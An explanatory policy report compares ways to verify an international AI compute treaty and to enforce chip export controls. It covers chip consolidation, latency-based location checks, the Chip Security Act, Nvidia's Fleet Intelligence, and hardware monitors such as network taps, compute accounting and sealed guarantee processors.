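| 100,000 | under 2 minutes | 2.8 hours | day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | day 1 |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days | day 10 |
| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days | day 100 |
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years | year 2 |
| 1 | 117 days | 32 years | none |

It makes sense to start with the largest clusters, because they are the most dangerous and the easiest to find. Clusters of exactly 1,000 or 100 H100s would come under monitoring shortly before they could finish a forbidden run that began on the first day. Clusters between those sizes would have more time relative to what they need. A cluster of 900 H100s, for example, could finish such a run in 13 days but would not have to come under monitoring until day 100.

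Scher and colleagues recognise that a staged approach gives states more opportunity to hide chips, but defend it by citing the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, which left out underground nuclear tests because they were hard for other countries to detect. Negotiators would still have to resolve the conflict between 120 days and two years. The shorter deadline looks unrealistic for small clusters, especially because the receiving sites may first have to build space for them.

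### The paper and the web version

*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a second version of the proposal, is on If Anyone Builds It, the companion website of a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. It makes the same case for consolidation, with the same 120 days and the same limit of 16 H100s, but distributes power differently. The paper gives control to an executive council initially made up of the United States and China, each with a veto. In the web version, an International Superintelligence Agency answers to a council of 15 states, the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected members, and most decisions need only a majority.

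The paper is also stricter about chips. It requires the inspectorate's approval for each transfer, whereas If Anyone Builds It requires only that inspectors have the opportunity to observe it. The paper also limits memory, which the web version does not, to make it harder to split an illegal training run among many small clusters. For a training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the paper requires written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. In the web version, the agency can block such a run if it does not get sufficient access to the data, but 30 days without a response from the agency counts as consent.

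These differences affect which countries would accept the treaty. Under the web version, a middle-sized country would have a vote in the conference of all member states, which sets overall policy, and a chance of a seat on the council, but under the paper's version it would at first have neither. The United States and China would probably prefer the paper's version, because a majority of other states could not overrule them.

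### Why sixteen H100s

The limit on unmonitored clusters follows from the limits on training. An H100 performs about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 8-bit numbers, a format known as FP8, which is twice its 16-bit rate. Scher and colleagues assume that a well-run job achieves half of this, or 10¹⁵ per second. Sixteen chips together then perform 1.6 × 10¹⁶ per second, and the time to reach the monitored threshold is

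10²² ÷ (1.6 × 10¹⁶) = 625,000 seconds,

or a little over seven days. More exact figures for the chip give 7.3 days. The ban on larger runs starts at a hundred times as much computing, which would take the same chips two years. An owner of 16 unmonitored H100s could therefore break the reporting rule in a week, but would need great patience to train a forbidden model.

Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in mid-2025, so the rule would affect very few individuals, and nobody would break it by accident with a few old games consoles. The threshold of 16 is still a judgement. In a note to its *Article II*, If Anyone Builds It describes 16 as twice the limit the book called clearly safe, and the paper allows the inspectorate to lower the threshold, perhaps to eight.

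The limit of 16 H100s looks extremely low compared with the largest training runs. Epoch AI estimates that by late 2025 the largest had used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which would take 16 H100s about a thousand years. Those runs caused no catastrophe, so a critic could reasonably ask for a higher limit, such as 64. Even if better algorithms cut the necessary computing tenfold, 64 H100s would take about 25 years to train an equivalent model, and the higher limit would let more university laboratories and small companies keep their machines on site.

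The problem with this proposal is that 64 H100s would pass the training ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP in six months. Anyone who accepts that ceiling has good reason to accept a cluster limit near 16 H100s, so the real dispute is about the ceiling. Because Scher and colleagues expect algorithms to improve, they set it slightly below the scale of models that were still near the leading edge in August 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. They cite research that found the computing needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued, a model that takes 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP today would need only 10²⁴ in less than six years, and they want a treaty that can last for decades.

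The same trend undermines the cluster limit. To keep the same effect on capability, the limit would have to fall from 16 H100s to about five after a year and to less than one after three years, when inspectors would be looking for single chips. Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate in the paper, the transformer design behind today's language models cut the computing power needed by a factor of seven. The draft therefore also restricts research on more efficient algorithms and on ways to spread training across many small sites. Consolidation cannot hold down AI capabilities for long unless those restrictions work as well, and research is harder to inspect than hardware. Scher and colleagues think inspecting research is possible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills.

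A lower limit is harder to enforce, because inspectors have to find more and smaller clusters. The MIRI researchers consider sites with 100,000 H100s easy to find and those with 10,000 probably easy too. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. On these estimates, inspectors may miss clusters several times larger than the treaty's limit of 16 H100s. A strict limit can still help, because law-abiding owners will report their chips and anyone who conceals 50 of them has to do it knowingly, perhaps with employees who might talk.

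### How widely the view is held

Koopmanschap and Barten compared the policies in eight proposals for international agreements on AI, and only the draft by Scher and colleagues lists consolidating chips in monitored facilities. Even an earlier catalogue of verification methods by a MIRI team omits it. Koopmanschap and Barten, however, adopt it for their own analysis.

The idea is less isolated than the count makes it look. Seven of the eight proposals include on-site inspectors, and seven include a register of chip locations. Four of the eight concentrate on verification methods and don't attempt a complete treaty, so the absence of consolidation from their lists doesn't show opposition to it. MIRI's draft is unusual in requiring small clusters to be brought together and in setting the size at which this applies very low. The next strictest proposal in the comparison regulates hardware through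 licences, starting at 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, or about 100 H100s.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist. They judged in 2025 that neither the United States nor China was worried enough about superintelligence to halt AI development, and they outline smaller steps that the two could take first, such as telling each other where their large data centres are. American legislators have been working on the narrower problem of tracking exported chips. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) lists audits, certifications and location checks, none of which would require buyers to bring their chips together. Such checks may be enough to show whether an exported chip has gone missing, but they are far less than MIRI wants for a treaty between rivals.

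### Cost, sovereignty and concentrated power

The cost of consolidation is separate from the cost of the training ban. The ban would stop the leading AI companies from developing larger models, and Scher and colleagues accept that it would hurt industry and financial markets. Consolidation would require inspectors, security equipment, some new buildings and the removal of small clusters. For a company that runs a few very large data centres, these costs are probably modest compared with the price of the chips. Consolidation would be harder on universities, start-ups and other organisations with between 16 and 1,000 H100s, which would lose direct access to their machines. Remote access would be a fair substitute for most of them, but not for a hospital that bought its own servers to keep patient data in the building.

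The US government could take control of chips under its power to seize private property for public use, as long as it paid compensation. Scher and colleagues also present monitoring as the option that preserves the most value, because unmonitored chips would have to be turned off or destroyed. That is a good argument for anyone who already accepts the ban, but a company that rejects the ban will see monitoring only as a loss.

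Sovereignty is a harder problem, because the draft gives foreign inspectors continuous access to sites that hold commercial and sometimes military secrets. Scher and colleagues cite the two resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant and the inspectors who must be present when American meat producers slaughter animals, but those inspectors work for the country they inspect. The nuclear agency's inspections are a closer precedent. For the most sensitive sites, the draft allows more automated monitoring and less access for foreigners. This may be politically unavoidable, but the argument for consolidation starts from the need for people to see the hardware, so the exception weakens it at the sites where a government would have most reason to cheat.

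Gathering chips also makes them easier to attack. The MIRI researchers count this as an advantage, because a country that broke the treaty would know that others could disable its chips quickly. *If Anyone Builds It* gives a precedent that the paper does not mention. Iran agreed in its 2015 nuclear deal to keep its working enrichment centrifuges at two sites, Natanz and Fordow, and Israel and the United States struck both in June 2025. Any government that considers declaring its data centres will know this history and will also notice the treaty's terms for leaving. A country can withdraw with 12 months' notice, but in that time it must give up its covered clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment or make them permanently inoperable. The United States or China might be strong enough to refuse, but most other countries would have to regard their signature as permanent.

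Critics also fear that the scheme would give governments too much power. Officials would know the location of nearly every significant AI cluster, track researchers and decide which training runs may proceed. An authoritarian government could use the same system to deny computing power to its opponents, and private ownership of the chips would offer little protection if the state controlled the building. Scher and colleagues admit the risk of abuse and propose narrow legal powers, transparency and control by several countries. Their main reply is that the alternative is worse. Without a treaty, they expect a private company to build superintelligence, leaving between one and ten people in control of the most powerful technology in the world.

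The strength of this reply depends on how soon one expects superintelligence. Anyone who thinks it is decades away would be accepting new state powers now to prevent a distant and uncertain concentration of power. The case for accepting them is much stronger if one expects superintelligence within a few years, but it would still matter who oversees the monitors. Under the paper's proposal, the governments of the United States and China would do this at first.

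## The case for using the security that chips already have

MIRI's treaty would have to work against a government that hides whole clusters and can tamper with chips in a laboratory. American export officials more often face a reseller who buys servers for a data centre in Malaysia and then ships them to Shenzhen. Supporters of using the security that chips already have generally accept that a state could defeat it, but they argue that it would still catch many resellers at little cost and that companies could start using it within months.

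Nobody knows how many chips these resellers move. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025, with as much computing power as one or two leading AI supercomputers had in early 2026. AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* gives about 100,000 for a single year, with a range of tens of thousands to a million. Jacob Feldgoise of CSET, the Georgetown research centre, told Tavenner that the figures are so uncertain because prosecutors and journalists have exposed a little over ten smuggling schemes, and researchers have to guess what share of the total those represent.

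The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that enforces export controls, uses trade data, intelligence, tips and visits to buyers to look for smuggling. Most AI chips are made outside the United States, and a chip may pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, so American officers rarely have a chance to intercept it. El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026) reports that in October 2026 they arrested a man accused of sending servers worth more than $300 million to China with papers for Malaysia and Singapore. A check on where the servers were running could have alerted them sooner.

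In *Location Verification for AI Chips* (Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, 2024), Brass and Aarne work out a way to check where chips are. They group adversaries by willingness to spend and fear of getting caught. A large American company will spend little on cheating and is very afraid of discovery. A shell company will spend much more but still wants to stay hidden. A hostile state has ample resources and may not care who finds out. Brass and Aarne think an imperfect check would deter the large company and probably the shell company, because the shell company would have to keep its false locations consistent all the time. A hostile state could get around the check, though at some expense and with some risk of mistakes.

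### How a delay becomes a distance

To start the check, a trusted server at a known place sends the chip a fresh random number. The chip signs the number with its private key and returns it. The server confirms the signature and notes how long the reply took. Because the server does all the timing, the scheme can work without an accurate clock in the chip.

Light travels through glass fibre at about 200 km per millisecond. The signal has to go out and come back, so

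greatest possible distance = (round-trip time ÷ 2) × 200 km per millisecond.

If a server in Singapore gets a chip's reply after 20 milliseconds, the signal had 10 milliseconds to travel each way, so the chip is within 2,000 km. The Chinese island of Hainan is just inside that range, so the chip could still be in China. A reply after 15 milliseconds would put the chip within 1,500 km and rule out both Hainan and the Chinese mainland. A chip in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, should reply well within that time.

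A smuggler could leave an ordinary computer in Johor to answer the server in place of a chip in Shenzhen. But the computer doesn't have the chip's private key, so it would have to forward the server's number to Shenzhen and wait for the chip to sign it, which would lengthen the response time the server measures.

The owner can also delay the reply on purpose, but that only makes the chip look farther away. Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* relies on this point, arguing that an attacker can add delay to a signal but never remove it. This is nearly right, but the figure of 200 km per millisecond assumes ordinary fibre. Light in a vacuum covers 300 km in that time, so an owner with an unusually fast link could make a chip look up to a third nearer than it is. Some other schemes estimate distance from the usual delay on a route, and they are easier to mislead because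 a private line can be much faster than the usual internet connection.

A Verifier who wants a limit that nobody can beat can assume that signals travel at the speed of light, 300 km per millisecond, which makes every circle 50% wider. Brass and Aarne found in tests with real network data that the Verifier would then be unable to confirm that many honestly declared chips, perhaps more than half, were nearby.

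### Slow networks and false alarms

Brass and Aarne illustrate the method with measured delays between data centres. The table gives two of their cases and a third pair of cities they mention, with approximate straight-line distances for comparison.

| Server | Chip | Actual distance | Round trip | Chip must be within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Osaka | Tokyo | 400 km | 9.3 ms | 933 km |
| Osaka | Shanghai | 1,360 km | 48.5 ms | 4,848 km |
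| Seoul | Shanghai | 870 km | 356 ms | 35,600 km |

The reply from Tokyo makes it implausible that the chip is in China. This conclusion depends on the fibre speed, because at 300 km per millisecond the circle would grow to 1,400 km and just reach Shanghai. The reply from Shanghai to Osaka shows only that the owner has failed to prove that the chip is outside China. The circle also covers all of Japan, so the chip could still be there, and an official would have to follow up.

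The signal between Seoul and Shanghai takes so long that it gives no information about distance, because no two places on Earth are more than about 20,000 km apart. Internet traffic often takes indirect routes. Brass and Aarne describe a message from Moscow to New York that travelled through northern Europe and covered 11,050 km instead of 7,500 km.

These errors fall mainly on honest owners with poor connections, because a slow network may leave a chip in Vietnam uncleared but can't clear one in Shenzhen. The regulator can reduce false alarms by placing servers closer to the chips. Thousands of chips in one building share a connection and will tend to fail together, so the regulator needn't investigate them one at a time.

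Export control needs few servers because the regulator only has to confirm that a chip is outside certain countries. Africa, Australia, western Europe and the Americas are far from China and Russia, so Brass and Aarne think several servers in each would be enough. Much of East Asia, parts of South-East Asia and eastern Europe would need one for each large city or small region. They estimate that several dozen servers would cover the world.

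More precise checks would need a denser network. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for location checks, talks about verifying that a chip stays within a 50-mile (80 km) radius. The reply would then have to arrive within 0.8 milliseconds, including the time the chip needs to compute its signature. The regulator would want a server in or near almost every city with a large data centre.

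### What it would cost

Brass and Aarne estimate that the system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Their tentative figures for each server are $1,500 to $3,000 for installation, then $2,000 to $6,500 a year. At the upper end of both ranges, 36 servers would cost $810,000 over three years, which is consistent with their estimate.

A later IAPS estimate, reported by Transformer, is much higher, at 100 to 500 servers costing about $25,000 each per year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million in total. Even the larger sum would buy only about 370 H100s at their release price, and a single smuggled shipment can contain 10,000. Governments would also have to pay people to investigate failed checks, which could easily cost more than the servers.

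Nvidia's recent data-centre chips can already sign messages, so a firmware or software update could add the rest of what the method needs. Transformer reports that researchers have demonstrated the method on H100s in rented Google servers, and that IAPS thinks it could be fully introduced in as little as six months.

IAPS also sees an advantage for exporters. If a buyer in a country with a smuggling problem can prove where its chips are, the US government has less reason to restrict sales to that whole country. CNAS (2025) likewise recommended software that would let an owner prove a chip was not in China.

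### Signals compared with inspections

CSET's 2026 report *Tracking AI Chips*, which Feldgoise wrote with Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, gives the most direct comparison with other methods. As he tells Tavenner, they considered five kinds of check:

- inspectors visit the site
- the owner sends chips in for inspection
- the owner shows the chips on video
- software keeps an inventory
- signals establish a location, through satellites, the network the chip connects to, or the delay of a reply

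Brass and Aarne required a method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only site visits and timed replies met all four requirements. The others were not secure enough, and some were also inaccurate or hard to verify. Satellite positioning, for example, is very precise outdoors, but they point out that data centres tend to block the signal and that even unsophisticated adversaries can falsify it.

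CSET then simulated more than ten million scenarios and calculated how many diverted chips each method would find per dollar. Site visits never did better than timed replies. This result is strong within the model, but every scenario shares the model's assumptions about how smugglers behave, and nobody has yet tested the result against a real smuggling network. Feldgoise himself says that location checks have serious limitations and that it is impossible to know how much smuggling the added cost would deter.

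Remote checks cost less than inspections because a server can check the same chip every day for almost nothing, while an inspector has to travel and sees a building only on the day of the visit. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* calls site inspections effective but labour-intensive. It suggests that BIS could accredit outside auditors to do more of them, but BIS has no such accreditation yet.

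CSET recommends timed replies as the main check and site visits as a supplement. An inspector can use a failed reply to decide which building to visit, and then find out whether the chips are gone or have a bad connection.

### Silence, copied keys and rented chips

A timed reply gives information only about chips that are switched on, connected and running the necessary software. A smuggler can prevent the chips from replying, and, as with other forms of attestation, the lack of a reply is ambiguous.

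A chip's failure to report is stronger evidence that something is wrong when reporting is mandatory. Under a voluntary system, most chips that don't report belong to honest customers who never signed up. But if every exported chip must report once a month, and 5,000 chips shipped to one new company in Malaysia fail to do so, there is good reason to send an official to check. The official may find that the company has dissolved and the chips are gone. Even so, the seller will know not to supply the same people again, and investigators can trace who paid.

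A copied key would do more damage, because a computer in Malaysia could then respond in place of a smuggled chip in China, and the regulator would record that chip as safe. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying chips by features of the hardware itself instead of by a stored key. Their method re-identified chips with up to 100 per cent accuracy in small-scale tests, but it would have to distinguish hundreds of thousands of chips to be useful to BIS.

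A company in China can also rent a chip in a permitted country over the internet, and that chip will pass a location check. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) traces several ways in which restricted chips reach Chinese users, including purchases by universities, shipments through South-East Asia and a web of company ownership behind an importer of $4.6 billion of hardware. Location checks are best suited to detecting the shipments. Investigators need company records to find out who controls a buyer, and the cloud provider's customer records to find out who is using a rented chip.

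Washington has had to deal with remote use separately. In January 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) noted growing interest in Congress in restricting cloud access, and the Commerce Department's new rule on remote access took effect on 19 November. The same memo described licences that reopened sales of Nvidia's H200 to China. A location check is of little use for a chip that its owner may legally keep in China, so the check's value depends on how strict the export rules are.

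### The Chip Security Act, May 2025 to December 2026

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and a bipartisan group introduced a matching bill in the House. The bill would require high-performance AI chips to have a "chip security mechanism" before export, and exporters would have to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. Companies would have 180 days to comply, which would be far too short for a new chip design but is close to the six months IAPS allows for a software update.

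Two months later, the White House supported the idea in its AI Action Plan, telling officials to explore location verification using features that chips already have. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill in March 2026. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports that prosecutors charged three people that month with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of chips to China.

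The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, recalls Nvidia's representatives privately telling him "of course we can do this", according to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026), which summarises an interview in MIT Technology Review. Foster added that they never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's questions. His account is therefore weak evidence, but Nvidia's own product supports his basic point that the technology works.

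The bill's supporters then turned to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for half a century. Mondaq's *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations* says the Senate added a version of the Chip Security Act to its draft, along with two other bills on chip exports. In November, The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported that the Trump administration had discussed the three bills with legislators but had not endorsed them.

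Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last necessary approval on 3 December 2026, according to people who spoke to Eastland. They said negotiators had changed the bills very little. Congress had not yet released the final text or voted on it.

As Eastland describes it, the Act would direct the Commerce Department to require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. The choice matters because CSET found inventory software too insecure, and a company could perhaps comply by running a program that lists its chips without reliably showing where they are. CSET recommends that BIS accept any method that meets CSET's four requirements. For now, only site visits and timed replies do. The Commerce Department could write that recommendation into its rules, but exporters would press it to accept something easier.

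The government would also depend on companies to report diversion or tampering. According to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the location data would go to companies, which would notify the authorities only if they had credible evidence of either. This protects customers' privacy, but the firm that sold the chips would make the first judgement about a suspicious buyer.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

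Nvidia was building its own location service while its industry association opposed the bill. In December 2025, TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* described the service as optional software that would use the chips' confidential-computing features and the delay of signals to Nvidia's servers. Nvidia introduced the product, now called Fleet Intelligence, that month and made it generally available in May 2026.

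Customers install a program, whose code is public, on their servers. It reads data such as temperature, power use and how busy the chips are, and sends them to Nvidia's cloud service, but it can't switch a chip off. CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag* (2026) says that the data also include network delay and that the chip signs them, so officials can compare the result with the address on an export licence.

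Coverage depends on the age of the chip. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) lists the Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations as compatible, but mentions signed attestation only for Blackwell and Vera Rubin. CafeF's description implies that signing works on all of Nvidia's data-centre chips. If TecnoAndroid is right, the tool's report on an H100, which is a Hopper chip, relies much more on software that the customer controls. The A100, which predates Hopper and has also been smuggled, is not on TecnoAndroid's list.

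At first the tool had little value against smuggling because nobody had to use it. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, pointed out that an operator with something to hide could decline. Nvidia began to change this in 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reported in November that cloud providers in the region had to enrol to become official Nvidia partners, which brings preferred access to chips. Elsewhere the tool was still voluntary, and Nvidia did not automatically receive location data from every customer who used it.

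On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require the tool at some foreign "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. It gave no starting date and did not explain exactly how it would verify a location during a BIS audit. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia also named no penalty for refusing. Nvidia can, however, stop selling to a customer who refuses.

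The requirement makes a missing report more informative, because a neocloud that has to report and doesn't will need to explain why. But it doesn't cover universities or ordinary resellers, and restricted chips have been smuggled through both. Unless Nvidia extends the requirement or the Chip Security Act does so by law, smugglers can keep buying through organisations that don't have to enrol.

CBS News reports that Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips. That is a small part of the world's stock. On Tavenner's figures, 450,000 chips are enough for one or two leading supercomputers, so the tool covers at most about half as many chips as one such machine contains. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund cites an estimate that Chinese buyers alone wanted 1.8 million of Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip, in a single year. Nvidia hasn't said how many of the 100,000 chips are outside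 the United States, where a location check would matter for export control.

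## The case for adding security to chips

A location check can show that a chip is probably still in Malaysia, but not what the chip is computing. It also relies on a private key that a determined owner might extract. Supporters of adding security regard both gaps as engineering problems. They would attach monitoring devices to chips already installed, or build stronger protection into later ones. Baker and colleagues looked for ways to evade each of the main methods and could outline a plausible defence against every one they found. But they expect that a determined state could get around the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress on a long list of open problems.

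### Monitors outside the chip

The proposal that changes the least hardware leaves the AI chip as it is and adds a separate device to monitor it. When the same chip runs the work and reports on it, better security means redesigning a very fast and expensive product. A separate monitor can be slow, simple and cheap. The two sides can agree on one open design for the monitor, and each can take apart a random sample of the devices to confirm that the factory followed it. To reassure the chip's owner that the monitor is not a spying device, the parties can keep it off the internet and have inspectors read its records on site, under supervision.

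A network tap is a monitor that copies data as it passes along a cable. Chips that train a large model together constantly exchange intermediate results, so the traffic between them can help show whether they are doing the declared job. Baker and colleagues propose that taps record a random sample of everything that enters and leaves the chips, including kernels, the small programs that tell a chip what arithmetic to do. The Verifier would re-run some kernels on trusted hardware to confirm that they do what they appear to do, then check whether the whole sample fits the code the owner declared.

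How much a tap can record depends on where it sits. The links inside a server carry terabytes per second and use proprietary designs, so tapping them would mean redesigning some of the most advanced hardware in the data center. The links between servers have more open specifications and carry around 100 gigabytes per second. Even that traffic would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so the taps would keep only samples. A tap between servers also misses the traffic among chips in the same server, of which an H100 server has eight. A tap outside Nvidia's Rubin rack would miss the traffic among 72 chips.

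Encryption makes tapping harder still, because a tap on the encrypted links in Blackwell and Rubin systems records nothing useful unless the owner shares the key. The owner could share keys only with hardware it supervises, or leave encryption off during normal work, which would reduce protection against thieves.

Taps are not ready for use in a treaty. In 2025 Baker and colleagues wrote that engineers still had to design suitable devices or find them among existing products. They also described as unsolved the last step, which is to prove from recorded traffic that a cluster ran only the declared program.

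### Repeating samples of the work

A Verifier can check a declaration more directly by repeating part of the work. During training, developers regularly save snapshots of the model, called checkpoints. The Verifier picks a checkpoint at random, uses the declared code and data to repeat the training up to the next checkpoint, and compares the result with the one the developer saved. If the declared job was running a finished model, the Verifier can regenerate a random sample of the model's answers.

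A small sample is enough to catch widespread cheating. If 5 per cent of the segments between checkpoints were false, 60 random checks would miss all of them less than 5 per cent of the time, because 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046. Random checks are much worse at finding rare discrepancies. An owner might join the records of two real training runs and present them as one, which could leave only one false segment in a thousand. Sixty checks would miss it 94 per cent of the time. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend adding tests that take little compute and cover every segment.

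The Verifier can also make a false history harder to construct. It can require the developer to start from verifiably random numbers and use the training data in a verifiably random order. It can test whether each checkpoint has memorised the data supposedly used most recently to train it. The few experiments run so far support these defences. A random order is impossible when a model generates its own training data as it learns, as in some forms of reinforcement learning.

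Repeating an honest computation does not always give exactly the same result, because results vary slightly with the type of chip and with random behaviour in the hardware. The Verifier has to remove this variation or allow for it. In some training experiments, the random variation was small compared with the signs of cheating.

Both sides also have to trust the machines that repeat the work. Baker and colleagues suggest a small "trusted cluster" that both sides guard. The Verifier supplies the chips and secures them. The inspected party controls the room around them, checks that nobody leaves with a storage device, and lets out only a small, agreed amount of information. The room may need metal shielding to block radio signals. These measures assure the Verifier that nobody has altered its computers and the inspected party that its model has not left the building.

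The Verifier can confirm the work that an owner declares by repeating samples of it. To detect undeclared work, the Verifier also needs an estimate of all the computing the site has done.

### A compute account

Compute accounting compares the total work a site did with the work its owner declared. Suppose a site has 1,000 chips, each with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and electricity meters show that all of them were busy for 30 days, or 2,592,000 seconds. If the chips averaged 40 per cent of their peak, they performed

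1,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 2,592,000 ≈ 1.04 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The owner declares jobs that add up to 7 × 10²³ FLOP, and the repeated samples confirm them. That leaves 3.4 × 10²³ FLOP unexplained, about a third of the total. MIRI's draft treaty would require approval for any training run above 10²² FLOP, and the unexplained third could contain a run 34 times that threshold.

But the 40 per cent is only an assumption. The table shows how the result changes with the chips' true average, known as their utilisation, while the declaration stays the same.

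| Utilisation | Work done (FLOP) | Unexplained (FLOP) | Unexplained share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27% | 7.0 × 10²³ | none | 0% |
| 30% | 7.8 × 10²³ | 0.8 × 10²³ | 10% |
| 40% | 10.4 × 10²³ | 3.4 × 10²³ | 32% |
| 50% | 13.0 × 10²³ | 6.0 × 10²³ | 46% |
| 90% | 23.3 × 10²³ | 16.3 × 10²³ | 70% |

According to Baker and colleagues, chip utilisation ranges from below 1 per cent to around 90 per cent, depending on the job, the hardware and how well the code is written. An average of 27 per cent would not be a sign that the owner was hiding anything. No meter can measure utilisation directly, but Baker and colleagues propose three ways to narrow the range.

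One way to check an owner's declared jobs is to count the hours that chips were active and assume that the jobs ran about as efficiently as good engineers could manage. The site in the example had 720,000 chip-hours. At 50 per cent utilisation, which is common in training, the declared work should have taken about 389,000 chip-hours, so the owner would have to explain the remaining 331,000. Under this assumption, an owner can't hide a forbidden run by blaming poor programming for the extra hours.

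It also makes honest owners look suspicious. If the chips really averaged 40 per cent and the owner declared everything, a fifth of the chip-hours would still seem to be missing. The Verifier could send engineers to help the owner reach the expected efficiency, perhaps with compensation. Between rival states, however, such help would transfer technology.

Another way to estimate how much computation chips perform is to measure their electricity use and multiply it by the number of operations they perform per unit of energy. That number varies with the number format, the amount of data moved to and from memory, the clock speed, the temperature and the age of the chip. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model, throughput varied by 1 to 2 per cent with the time of day.

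Training programs also repeat some calculations on purpose, because this can be faster than fetching a stored result. The repeats use electricity but don't count towards the size of the declared job. A treaty could limit them, although a complete ban would make training substantially less efficient. Power readings are easier to interpret when a finished model is running, because that normally involves no such repeats.

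The third approach compares power use and network traffic over time with the pattern that the declared job should produce. The Verifier could find the expected pattern by running the job on similar chips, or the owner could calculate it. It is not yet clear whether an owner could imitate the pattern of a permitted job using fewer chip-hours and use the saved hours for something else.

All three approaches depend on regular physical access. Inspectors have to install and seal the meters, return to check the seals, and look for hidden cables and unmetered generators. A few ordinary meters can cover a whole data centre, but they also measure the power used by cooling, networking and CPUs, which the Verifier has to subtract. Sensors on individual chips would be more precise, but the world would need millions of them, and some servers would have to be redesigned to fit them. None of the three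 approaches helps with undeclared clusters.

Small errors become serious at large sites. At a site with a million H100s, a 5 per cent error equals the work of 50,000 chips. At 40 per cent utilisation, those chips could reach MIRI's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 14 hours. Baker and colleagues accept that external monitoring is imprecise and best suited to agreements that can tolerate a small undeclared fraction. They expect it to be most useful early in an agreement, before better algorithms make that fraction more dangerous.

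*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) mentions a prototype that takes high-resolution power measurements. The prototype shows that engineers can attach such a sensor, but a Verifier would also need tests of how well the readings distinguish a declared job from a forbidden one when the owner is trying to deceive the Verifier.

### A guarantee processor in a sealed enclosure

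A more ambitious design puts the monitor next to the AI chip and seals both in one box. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), a study for the British government research funder ARIA, describes this design, which it calls flexHEG. It is based on an idea of David Dalrymple, a co-author. The monitor, called the "guarantee processor", is a small, general-purpose computer between the AI chip and everything outside the box. It can examine the data and instructions that go in and out, check them against a rule and sign the result. The box stops the owner from interfering with either processor, and a tamper response wipes the keys if someone tries to open it.

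The guarantee processor could certify, for example, that a company trained a model with less than 10²⁵ FLOP, without revealing the exact figure, the code or the data. That would address one of the main objections to inspections between rivals. Parties could also program it to enforce a limit by stopping any run that reaches it.

Counting the FLOP behind one model is difficult when thousands of chips contribute to it. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends its result to chip B, which performs another 1,000 and sends the new result back. The true total is 3,000. If each chip kept a single running total and added whatever total arrived with the data, A would add B's 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000, counting its own 2,000 twice.

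Petrie and Aarne avoid this by keeping a separate entry for every chip. Each guarantee processor starts its own count at zero and attaches its full list of counts to any data it sends. The receiving processor adds any chips missing from its own list and keeps the higher number for any chip that appears in both lists. In the example, A ends up with 2,000 for itself and 1,000 for B, which gives the correct sum. A list covering a million chips would take only about 30 megabytes.

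An owner could still divide a large run into several small ones by saving a partly trained model and loading it later as if it were ordinary data. To prevent this, the guarantee processor could require an auditor to vouch for incoming data, or accept the data only after a long delay. In Petrie and Aarne's example, each run is limited to 10²⁶ FLOP and the next run cannot use its result for three months, so reaching 10²⁷ FLOP in steps would take more than two years. But the delay would also apply to legitimate data that no auditor had examined.

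The guarantee processor also needs a way to check that the AI chip did the arithmetic it was supposed to do. In the version that Petrie and Aarne consider most valuable, developers' software declares each operation as it happens, and the guarantee processor recalculates a random part of the results. They suggest a guarantee processor fast enough to check one of the 192 main computing units in a Blackwell chip, so a second AI chip isn't required. They expect the declaration system to need significant research before anyone could use it.

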